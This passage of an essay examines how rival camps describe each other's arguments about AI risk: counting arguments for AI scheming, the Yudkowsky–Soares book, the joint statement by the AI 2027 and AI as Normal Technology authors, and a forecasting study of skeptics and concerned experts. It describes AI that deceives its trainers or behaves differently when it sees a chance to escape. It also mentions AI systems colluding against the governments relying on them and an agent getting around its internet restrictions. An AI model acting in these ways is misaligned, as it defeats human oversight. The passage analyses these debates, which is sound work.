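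Both calculations treat everything they count as equally likely. In the second, the simple rule does better because it leaves more switches free, and the advantage grows with the number of unseen questions. With ten such questions and enough switches, each wrong way to answer would need ten extra switches. The rule would then account for about half of all the settings, but only one of the 1,024 possible ways to answer.

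Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has used counting arguments to warn about deceptive AI, objected that Belrose and Pope's parody fails because it counts the wrong things, so its failure is not evidence for or against scheming. His example was a dataset whose points lie on a line. Many different programs draw the same line, since a programmer can add any number of meaningless comments to the shortest one without changing what it does. If one counts programs, there are more ways to learn the line than to memorize the points, even though there seems to be only one way to learn the line and a huge number of ways to memorize the points.

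However, counting settings doesn't show that scheming is likely either. Suppose another network has 12 switches, and eight of them must be set correctly to give it the goal its developers intended. The other four can be in any position, so 2⁴ = 16 settings produce that goal. A schemer can have any goal, so the switches that store its goal can be in any position, but others must be set correctly for the planning that deception requires. If planning takes six switches, 64 settings produce schemers, which is 80% of the two groups combined. If it takes ten, only four do, or 20%. The result depends on how complicated scheming is compared with having the intended goal, and nobody knows how to measure that in a real network.

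Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, gave the case for expecting the smaller number. Specifying the goal of helpfulness takes some information, whereas a program with no specified goal can use whatever random data is in memory as its goal. He granted that deception also takes extra computation, because a deceiver has to track both the truth and its story. But he thought this mattered little in a discussion of very powerful AI, since assuming such a system already means assuming that it can plan and deceive.

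### Whether this was anyone's argument

Hubinger told Belrose and Pope that they had "basically no chance" of passing his ideological Turing test. He said that the counting arguments he liked had always been about the settings of a network's parameters. He accepted that some people might make the simpler argument that their essay rebuts.

Other commenters defended the essay by quoting a talk in which Hubinger compared three kinds of well-behaved AI to Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. In the comparison, Christ wants exactly what God wants, the Luthers follow the Bible, and the Pascals obey because obeying benefits them, as a schemer would. Hubinger said one could get a first idea of how simple each kind was by "doing a counting argument", which meant asking how many models of that kind there were. One defender thought the greater number of Pascals would hardly matter unless each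 were about equally likely. Another had discussed the essay's ideas with dozens of people, none of whom had mentioned Hubinger's argument about programs.

On the other side, a commenter pointed out that people who make these arguments nearly always talk about "bits" and "complexity". Those terms make sense only if one is counting programs or parameter settings, because a complicated goal takes more bits to specify.

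Hubinger's objection seems justified as a statement of his own view, since his talk introduced the count as a way to measure simplicity. But the essay mainly discusses Carlsmith's report, and one of the essay's two authors said that they had assumed the report was enough context. A reader of the talk could also easily have taken the Pascals literally, and Hubinger is partly responsible for that misreading because he explained the argument with an analogy and kept the mathematics for critics.

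Hubinger also admitted that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely. He was willing to count settings in real neural networks, but didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do it effectively. His correction therefore answered the parody of the method but didn't show what the method would imply about scheming.

Carlsmith's report contains the four steps, but according to one commenter he was explaining that argument rather than endorsing it, and he warned that nobody could apply the principle of indifference without considering the kinds of network that training favors. After reading a draft of the essay, he told Belrose and Pope that he preferred what he calls the "hazy" counting argument. On that argument, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves "substantive weight" unless someone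 can explain why training won't select a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reported that Carlsmith preferred the hazy argument, quoted it in full and replied that the parody works just as well against it. So they didn't misread him, but they spent most of the essay on the strict version, which he didn't favor, and discussed his preferred one only near the end. They defended this by saying that the two versions have much the same structure and that the strict one is at least clear about what it counts.

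Belrose and Pope went wrong there because the two versions support different conclusions. The strict argument implies that schemers are likely, and the parody is a good reason to doubt it. The hazy argument implies only that people should take scheming seriously until they have evidence against it. Overfitting deserved the same treatment before anyone had trained large networks, and researchers came to worry about it less because of experiments. The parody therefore shows what kind of evidence could answer Carlsmith, but it doesn't supply that evidence for scheming. Belrose and Pope also gave other reasons to expect honest systems. For example, they argued that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer would have to change its behavior suddenly when it saw a chance to escape. These reasons are relevant but too brief and speculative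 to support a figure as low as 0.1%.

Carlsmith denied that the essay had surveyed the main arguments about scheming, but he welcomed the criticism. He thought such arguments had received far too little direct attention, and wrote that if they all turned out to be bogus, that would be an important reason for him to lower his estimate of the overall risk.

At least one reader first rated the essay +9 for its comparison with overfitting, then lowered the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment.

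### A weaker claim than the book's

The dispute about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) concerns both how confident Yudkowsky and Soares are and how they argue. They are nearly certain that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would kill everyone.

Barnett and colleagues complained that the book doesn't clearly state its premises, and that it is hard to reply to something that is "more of an extended metaphor than an argument". Readers who have to find the premises themselves will also be tempted to choose ones they can believe. The obvious change is to lower the probability of catastrophe. Many people who worry about AI, including Bengio, defend the weaker claim that there is a serious chance of catastrophe and therefore a strong case for caution.

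A reader who concludes that the two men are warning about a serious possibility has misread the book and replaced their view with a weaker one that more people could accept. Soares puts the odds of extinction above 95% and objects even to the word "risk".

The restatement is more useful when it is openly offered as an improvement. Someone can argue that Yudkowsky and Soares are too confident, but that a smaller chance of everyone dying would still justify much of what they want. They partly agree, since they consider a 50% chance more than enough to act on. An argument that needs only 50% is also easier to defend than one that needs 95%, because it can survive several of the optimists' objections.

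How far the claim can be weakened and still support a halt depends on what people expect to gain from superintelligence. Suppose a government values a good future with superintelligence at 1, a future without it at 0.6, and extinction at 0. If the chance of extinction is p and the future is otherwise good, building superintelligence is worth 1 − p, so the government should refuse to build it only if p is above 40%. It would support a halt at Soares's 95% or at 50%, but go ahead at 10%. If it valued the future without superintelligence at 0.95, any p above 5% would be enough for a halt. So "a serious chance" may justify a halt for one government and only better safety tests for another. This gives Yudkowsky and Soares a practical reason to resist the milder wording, besides not believing it.

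### The book and the counting argument

The book's online supplement revived the counting dispute. Its answer to why an AI would steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward is "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay thought this was just the kind of argument the essay criticizes.

The reader wanted to persuade people not to build superintelligence and believed, for other reasons, that it might kill everyone. But the supplement's answer, taken alone, would also imply that image classifiers and speech synthesizers can't work, since there are many ways to do well on their training data too. The reader mentioned a video game experiment in which a system learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right edge of the level. The researchers fixed this by moving the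 coin in only a couple of percent of the training rounds. Countless strange rules would still have fitted the new training data, but the system learned to go for the coin.

Another commenter replied that everyone who makes such arguments weights the possibilities by how likely training is to produce them. Even with that weighting, the commenter thought, the outcomes that people wouldn't want vastly outweigh the ones they would. The reader asked what the counting still contributed. The number of possibilities matters very little when some are much more probable than others. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but someone who guesses about 60% will be close.

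The reader took the supplement's one-line answer literally, which is fair because the page was written for a public that has never heard of weighted counts. The other commenter improved the argument considerably by adding a premise that the answer leaves out, that the unwanted goals are still more likely after weighting. But the coin game is some evidence against that premise, at least for simple systems, and the commenter defended it mainly by saying that every reasonable weighting seemed to give the same result. Anyone who answers the improved argument should credit it to the commenter, unless Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is what they meant.

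## A joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams, whose forecasts are opposed, wrote a joint statement in November 2025 after several months of describing each other's views in essays and debates. Disputes over what someone meant, like the one about counting arguments, are less likely when both sides have to approve the same text.

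### The scenario and the essay

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of how AI might surpass people at everything within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material to make it more engaging. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains models that are especially good at AI research. By early 2026, it makes progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. By January 2027, its newest model has tripled the pace, and during that year AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks. In the worse of the story's two endings, the United States and China rely on AI systems to defend them against each other, but the systems make a deal between themselves instead.

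Two weeks later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented a very different view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so a normal technology can still be important. They argue that better AI methods change society only after companies build products from them and people reorganize their work around those products, which takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. In the future they describe, people and organizations stay in control of AI, and controlling it becomes a growing part of many jobs.

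Both titles misled readers. AI 2027's writers considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were later. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, added a note explaining this in November 2025. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a specific one gives people a hypothesis to examine even if it is improbable.

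Narayanan and Kapoor had more trouble with the word "normal". In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that they had never meant "nothing to see here". They considered "AI as Technology" a better title in principle, but thought it wouldn't have signaled their opposition to treating AI as an exception. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the phrase naturally brings to mind smartphones, apps and autocorrect. That seems fair, since few people who hear it think of the industrial revolution.

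### How each side described the other

In the summer of 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique that argues against six theses it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor. It quotes long passages from their essay, so readers can compare each thesis with the original, and it usually labels its guesses. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor had given no date for transformative AI, so the critique infers a delay of perhaps 50 to 100 years from their remark that nobody at the start of the industrial revolution could have predicted electricity. It calls this "our guess at their position".

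The summary of their first thesis is less accurate. According to the critique, Narayanan and Kapoor think worries about safety may keep people from using AI for decades. The essay does say this about uses such as medicine and criminal justice, but it says other uses will spread slowly because organizations change slowly, as factories did with electricity even though their owners weren't afraid of it. The critique therefore can cite a chatbot that its company released without proper testing as proof that people aren't cautious, and leave the second reason mostly unanswered.

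AI 2027's better reply is that the most aggressive users will set the pace. In the scenario, the important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can start using a new model the day it finishes training, without waiting for approval from a body such as a hospital committee, and may use it to build the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of AI as Normal Technology.

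Narayanan and Kapoor thought the critique, which they attribute to Alexander, was written in good faith but "mostly talks past us". Alexander was surprised that they had hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in AI research. They admitted that they should have been clearer, and explained that they don't expect it to produce superintelligence because the main obstacles lie outside AI systems and can't be removed by designing better ones. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong if AI did achieve recursive self-improvement.

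Another misunderstanding concerned Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events. Alexander answered that there is no reason to think evolution on the savanna gave humans the best possible forecasting ability. But Narayanan and Kapoor count tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they had never claimed that biology alone had reached the limit. Their clarification also makes the prediction less likely to be proved wrong because, as in Grace's argument about tools, progress in AI would help the human forecasters too.

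The AI 2027 side had complaints too. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that trying to stop the spread of AI would concentrate the market and hurt open-source development. The critique called this a strawman. Its writers said that they didn't want to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone, and that perhaps no safety group did.

The two sides disagreed even about the present. The critique cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that both sides seemed to grow more certain as evidence came in.

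The co-authors preferred moderated conversations to written rebuttals and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. Participants could ask stupid questions in private, and they edited each conversation before anyone else saw it.

### The eleven points

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote the first draft of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) after talking to both sides. Kapoor and Narayanan on one side, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen on the other, then revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The article doesn't represent Alexander's views.

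Much of the joint statement depends on the term "strong AGI", which the writers define as something like "humans in the cloud". Such systems would learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and would do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

| Both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | The scenario's authors think it may stop being normal somewhat earlier |
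| 2. Strong AGI developed and deployed soon would not be normal | Whether this is likely to happen |
| 3. AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much benchmark scores say about real work |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not come this decade | How long these faults will last |
| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Whether something far bigger will quickly follow |
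| 6. Alignment is unsolved | Whether other controls can work without it |
| 7. AI must not make important decisions or run critical systems | The scenario's authors might allow it after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting help | None stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI | None stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
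| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion at all |

The first point of the joint statement, published in Asterisk, is a bigger concession by the AI 2027 side than it looks. In it, all five writers say that AI will continue to spread through the economy fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives. The earlier critique had cited today's doctors and programmers as evidence that AI spreads abnormally fast. Alexander may still believe that, but three of his co-authors signed the milder claim.

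Narayanan and Kapoor made their main concession in the second point. They agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years, "things would not be normal at all". When machines took over a task in the past, people moved to other tasks. Strong AGI would by definition also be better than people at learning the new tasks, so people could no longer adapt this way. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful. This is a much clearer test than they gave in September, when they described their thesis as a causal framework that many readers find almost tautological.

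But "developed and deployed" can be read in two ways. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be created in a laboratory because it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which limits how fast it can arrive. In AI 2027, the company's own use of its models is enough to set off an intelligence explosion before the public has the most capable ones. The joint article also doesn't say that the early arrival of strong AGI would be a catastrophe, so all five could agree that it would be abnormal without having to say whether anyone would survive it.

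### What both sides could accept

Both sides approved the article's wording of their opposing views, which is not true of any of the one-sided restatements in earlier sections. The article also supplied some missing details, including that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The guess about their timeline in the critique was therefore reasonable, although it concerned a different milestone.

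Joint approval is weaker evidence that the groups understand each other. Each side could correct the sentences about itself, so neither had to show that it could explain the other's reasoning without help. Carlini came closest to doing that in his first draft, but the article doesn't say how much the others changed it.

The two sides also found it easier to agree on sentences that committed them to little. They think it "possible" that AI will match experts on the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none of them would be "that surprised" if AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They all say that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Someone who puts the chance of that at 45% can accept the sentence, and so can someone who puts it at 1%, though the first person has far more reason to prepare. AI 2027 agrees "only barely", as Kokotajlo's median was 2030,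 Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035.

Those dates were later than in April, when the three medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. The writers attribute the change to events and a better forecasting model, and don't mention anything the other side said.

The joint article includes neither side's strongest case. It gives the AI 2027 team's view that controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, but leaves out their reasoning. In their earlier critique, they compared ordinary safeguards to protecting yourself from the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, with a good password. The Mossad has the resources to find another way in, so it is better not to have it as an enemy. The article also omits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, made in their earlier guide, that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

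This disagreement matters most for existential catastrophe, and the compromise was to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly. The OpenAI agent that got around its internet restrictions in September 2026 partly supports both sides. Monitoring caught it quickly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but the restrictions had failed against a system well short of strong AGI.

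The policy points are also the easiest ones. The article doesn't propose slowing AI down, although the AI Futures Project has since worked on proposals for pacing American AI development. It also leaves open whether governments should try to stop powerful AI from spreading, an approach that "AI as Normal Technology" opposes. Narayanan and Kapoor started with easy measures because, they argued, there is little hope for more radical policies if people can't carry out the ones both sides support.

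The most informative part of the article may be a footnote about a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. So even if every shared prediction comes true by 2029, that will do little to show which side is right. The writers said they were working together on measures that could distinguish the two futures sooner. A reader asked what the writers would have to observe in the next two or three years to change their minds. The article doesn't settle that question, though an adversarial collaboration has to do so in advance.

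According to a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan had earlier told an interviewer that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

### How the scenario's authors graded themselves

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on AI 2027's numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, and that most of its descriptive predictions were on pace.

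AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category.

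A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the average hides the most important prediction, how much AI speeds up AI research. By the group's own estimate, the actual speedup was only 17% of the speedup in the story at that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already explained that this was mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers at the start of 2025. The gap still matters, since everything dramatic in the story follows from faster research.

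The AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026 and put the pace at 70% to 90%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean AI sped up, because the group had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Its largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI. In AI 2027, China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign that this had happened.

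These misses fit what Narayanan and Kapoor had written about Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, that it was eerily accurate about the technology but generally wrong about its effects on society. They think technical progress is easier to predict than what people do with it. OpenAI's revenue is evidence for the other side, because customers' spending on AI grew at least as fast as a very aggressive forecast had assumed.

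### Forecasts since the joint article

The scenario authors' timelines grew longer during 2025, then shortened again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

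In August the group added a simple way to estimate that date. It assumes that the speedup AI gives to programmers, minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

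log₂(19/1) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

or until about spring 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives 44 months and a date in 2030. Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave dates similar to the group's main estimate. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence, though the group admitted that it might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed its views.

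The August forecasts are also now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, which some of the authors had already been assuming. This condition makes the forecasts harder to compare with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, in which regulation and other human choices are among the main reasons to expect slow change.

Narayanan hasn't publicly moved toward the other side. In July 2026 he gave a keynote at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, called *What will be left for us to work on?* He defended the normal technology framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and explained why he wasn't very worried about recursive self-improvement. However, the joint article says that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to be continuous but to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. They made the same point in their earlier critique, noting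 that Mount Everest is continuous too, but nobody would want to ski down it. If Narayanan means a sudden jump by "discontinuity", the future they fear could arrive without one.

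## The Forecasting Research Institute's test of mutual understanding

Neither the AI 2027 team nor the AI as Normal Technology team had to explain the other's reasoning without help when they wrote their joint statement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had asked 22 people to do roughly that in the spring of 2023, because readers of an earlier study suspected that its participants had never understood each other.

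### The 2022 tournament

The earlier study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts), according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. They forecast the chances of disasters from nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI, among other things. FRI gave them incentives both to be accurate and to share persuasive arguments.

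The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts gave higher probabilities for every possible cause of extinction, but the gap was much larger for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the tournament's article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, reports that neither side did much to change the other's mind in four months of discussion.

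Several readers blamed the tournament's set-up. In comments that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while working on a dozen other questions. Damien Laird wrote that the teams posted less as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also blamed himself a little, because he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten some smart people thought AI was hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

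Other readers suspected the opposite, that the experts talked too much to people who shared their worldview and too little to thoughtful skeptics. Both complaints imply that the groups would agree more if they spent longer together and heard the best advocates, and FRI designed its follow-up partly to test this.

### Who took part in 2023

The follow-up ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. FRI invited 11 skeptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, written good explanations and worked well with others. If FRI selected them by their final forecasts, it excluded any skeptics the tournament had already persuaded, which would leave a group that was harder to persuade.

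To find 11 concerned participants, FRI started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. This recruitment answers the complaint that the tournament lacked people who could make the case for worry. But it also means the concerned group probably held views common among people close to Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study and whose staff recommended some of the skeptics' reading. A different group of worried people might have stressed other arguments.

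Before the discussions, FRI asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and related material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The readings and sessions were for the skeptics, so the study did more to teach them the case for worry than to teach the concerned group the case against it.

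Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. At that rate, a participant would have had about four calls in eight weeks and met at most four of the eleven people on the other side. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on important disagreements and stepped in when the tone became combative.

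FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31.

### How the estimates moved

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at the start and again at the end.

| Group | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% and 3% |
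| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% and 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% and 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% and 55% |

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typo. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. The skeptics' median rose but their mean fell, because the skeptic who started at 3% must have dropped to 2% or less, and that change alone outweighs all the others.

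How much closer the groups came depends on the measure. The gap between their medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and nearly all of that change came from the concerned group. Measured as odds, the concerned group's median started at 1 to 3 (a 25% chance) and the skeptics' at 1 to 999 (a 0.10% chance), so the concerned group's odds were 333 times as high. At the end they were still about 208 times as high.

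The skeptics don't account for most of the decline in the concerned group's estimates. In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to react. One concerned participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because the shift in public opinion had made a coordinated slowdown of AI research more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because the people who mattered were taking the risk more seriously than expected. A third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation.

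Those three forecasts fell by a total of 38 percentage points. The mean forecast of the 11 people in the concerned group fell by 4.6 points, or about 51 points in total. So roughly three quarters of the group's decline came from the three people who cited policy.

The skeptics' arguments may still have contributed to the third of these changes. That participant's original model had barely included regulation, and several skeptics kept arguing that society's response would matter as much as the technology. Blake, for example, said that anyone assessing the risk should look at "our collective vulnerabilities" as much as at technical progress. (All names are aliases, with initials A to K for skeptics and P to Z for concerned participants.) But this change accounts for only three of the 51 points. Of the other three people who lowered their forecasts, one had learned more about how often species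 died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability to "takeover", and one gave no reason.

Small changes are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked 29 scholars from 13 such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. In FRI's study, 11 of the 22 participants moved toward the other side. But the participants gave exact percentages, so the study recorded shifts that a scholar looking back on a project might not think worth mentioning.

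### The two versions of each case

In a survey at the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the best three arguments that each side had put forward. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers under headings and compared what each camp wrote about its own case with what its opponents wrote. These are the headings for the case that the risk is low:

| Skeptics' own arguments | Concerned participants' version |
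|---|---|
| Many things would all have to go wrong in a short time | Many things, some of them unprecedented, would all have to go wrong |
| Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | The case for risk is mostly theoretical |
| Little evidence suggests that AI will want to harm large numbers of people | None |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | People can stop dangerous AI, as they have controlled other dangerous technologies |
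| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | None |

And these are the headings for the case that it is high:

| Concerned participants' own arguments | Skeptics' version |
|---|---|
| Many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive | None |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to something this new | Forecasting tools work badly in unprecedented situations |
| Progress is fast and on a steep path | Progress has been fast, often faster than predicted |
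| Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| Alignment is hard and nobody knows how to do it | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Short-term incentives make developers careless | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| None | Powerful technology that people understand poorly is risky in itself |
| None | Extreme dangers deserve caution even if they are unlikely |

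Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from this comparison that each group had a good model of the other, but they didn't give a score. In a simple count, which is not theirs, eight of the twelve arguments match clearly and a ninth, about solving alignment and control, matches more loosely. The concerned group left out two of the skeptics' arguments. The skeptics left out one of the concerned group's and added two of their own.

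That is a respectable result, and some individual answers are very good. Stella, a concerned participant, explained that the case for risk relies on long chains of reasoning with no direct evidence and on vague concepts such as "intelligence", and that such arguments are often wrong. This explanation is clearer than most of what the skeptics wrote about the same objection. It also uses the vocabulary of experienced forecasters, who like to ask how often similar claims have turned out to be true.

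### What each side left out

The concerned group's omission of timing is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the answers. At least two concerned participants knew the argument. Quentin wrote in the survey that the most interesting and helpful point from the skeptics was how long it might take to integrate AI into the economy. Zoe wrote that turning AI into products that change the economy is much harder than building impressive demonstrations, and Ash, a skeptic, gave nearly the same reason for thinking 2100 too soon. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Quentin and Zoe in a later part of their report, about timelines, but their list of what the concerned group said has no heading for timing.

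The more serious omission is the skeptics' fourth argument, which is about what AI systems would want, a question that Rosenberg and colleagues consider one of the main sources of the disagreement. Claire, for instance, thought AI was just as likely to become benevolent as malevolent. Of the concerned participants, Zoe came closest to making this argument, writing that killing everyone would probably require an AI that actively wanted to. Perhaps the others had heard the argument and didn't think it was one of the skeptics' best.

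The count understates how much the skeptics' omission matters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum post about the study noticed that the skeptics' version lacked the first argument on the concerned group's own list. The argument is that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, the same reversal that a reader had proposed for Grace's list of gaps. A skeptic who accepts that progress is fast, alignment is hard and developers are careless, but misses this point, sees three separate steps on the way to an unlikely disaster, while concerned participants see three reasons why disaster will happen unless someone prevents it.

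Rosenberg and colleagues print only one survey answer under that heading, Yael's "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", so even the concerned group didn't make this argument much in the survey. But others had made it during the project. On a call, Wesley told Blake that AI development could go many ways and that very few of them leave humans alive. On the forum, Teshi compared the two styles of reasoning in a way that showed he or she understood the skeptics rather well. In Teshi's description, skeptics multiply the chances of everything that has to go wrong ("default-success"), while concerned people multiply the chances of everything that has to go right ("default-failure").

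The skeptics' two additions are reasons for caution that someone can accept without thinking catastrophe likely. Flint called very advanced AI a significant risk in itself, while Claire and Eve argued for preparing for the worst or taking precautions. The skeptics may have credited their opponents with these reasons because they themselves found them persuasive.

### How well the comparison measures understanding

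Both groups have a heading saying that alignment is hard, but the reasons under it differ. Among the concerned participants, Stella wrote that many competent people had already tried to solve it and made very little progress, and Riley wrote that an AI has to aim at a "very narrow and delicate target" if human civilization is to survive. Among the skeptics, Ash wrote that ensuring safety would be hard because people can't imagine every possible scenario, while Kim and Ike named the difficulty without explaining it. A concerned participant would probably accept the skeptics' heading but find little of their own reasoning under it.

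The answers about progress differ in a similar way. Xander and Pascal, both concerned, extrapolated from trends in efficiency, spending and computing power. The skeptics mostly observed that AI had improved faster than people had predicted. A forecaster will naturally find that impressive, but it doesn't show where the trends lead.

Headings can also add points missing from the quoted answers, as when the concerned group's version of the fifth skeptical argument mentions other dangerous technologies. In the two answers that Rosenberg and colleagues quote for it, Ume wrote that dangers would become apparent in time for people to deal with them, and Teshi wrote that people could make progress by trial and error. Neither included the point James made for the skeptics, that experts underrate very good but imperfect safeguards.

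A bigger problem is that the lists pool the answers of eleven people. Suppose each person on one side has only a 20% chance of naming any given argument from the other side. The chance that at least one of the eleven names it is

1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 91%.

The group's list would then probably contain five or six of the opponents' six arguments, although the average member had named only about one. Something close to this may have happened. Rosenberg and colleagues quote two of the eleven skeptics (18%) under instrumental convergence and two under careless developers. It is therefore safer to say that the members of each group could, between them, state most of the other side's arguments.

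Participants were asked for the *best* three arguments on each side, so someone might understand an argument perfectly but leave it out as weak. Someone might also name an argument without being able to explain it. Since nobody could give more than three, a low count for one person doesn't show ignorance. Because the comparison uses only answers from the end of the project, it can't show whether eight weeks of discussion improved anyone's understanding, or whether the skeptics had already learned the main arguments in the tournament.

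Rosenberg and colleagues made the comparison themselves, knowing who had written what, although the opponents were best placed to judge the summaries of their views. Nobody ran a blind version, as an ideological Turing test requires. With the material they already had, the researchers could have removed the names, mixed the skeptics' own answers with the concerned group's summaries of them, and asked the skeptics to identify which ones the concerned group had written.

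Other skeptics summarized the case for worry in neutral language, but Blake wrote in character, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their attachment to "irrelevancies like base rates". Unlike Ilya Somin, Blake included aggressive rhetoric. But the concerned participants' own answers are much more polite about the skeptics, so in a contest the insults might have revealed that Blake was imitating them.

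### What participants thought of each other

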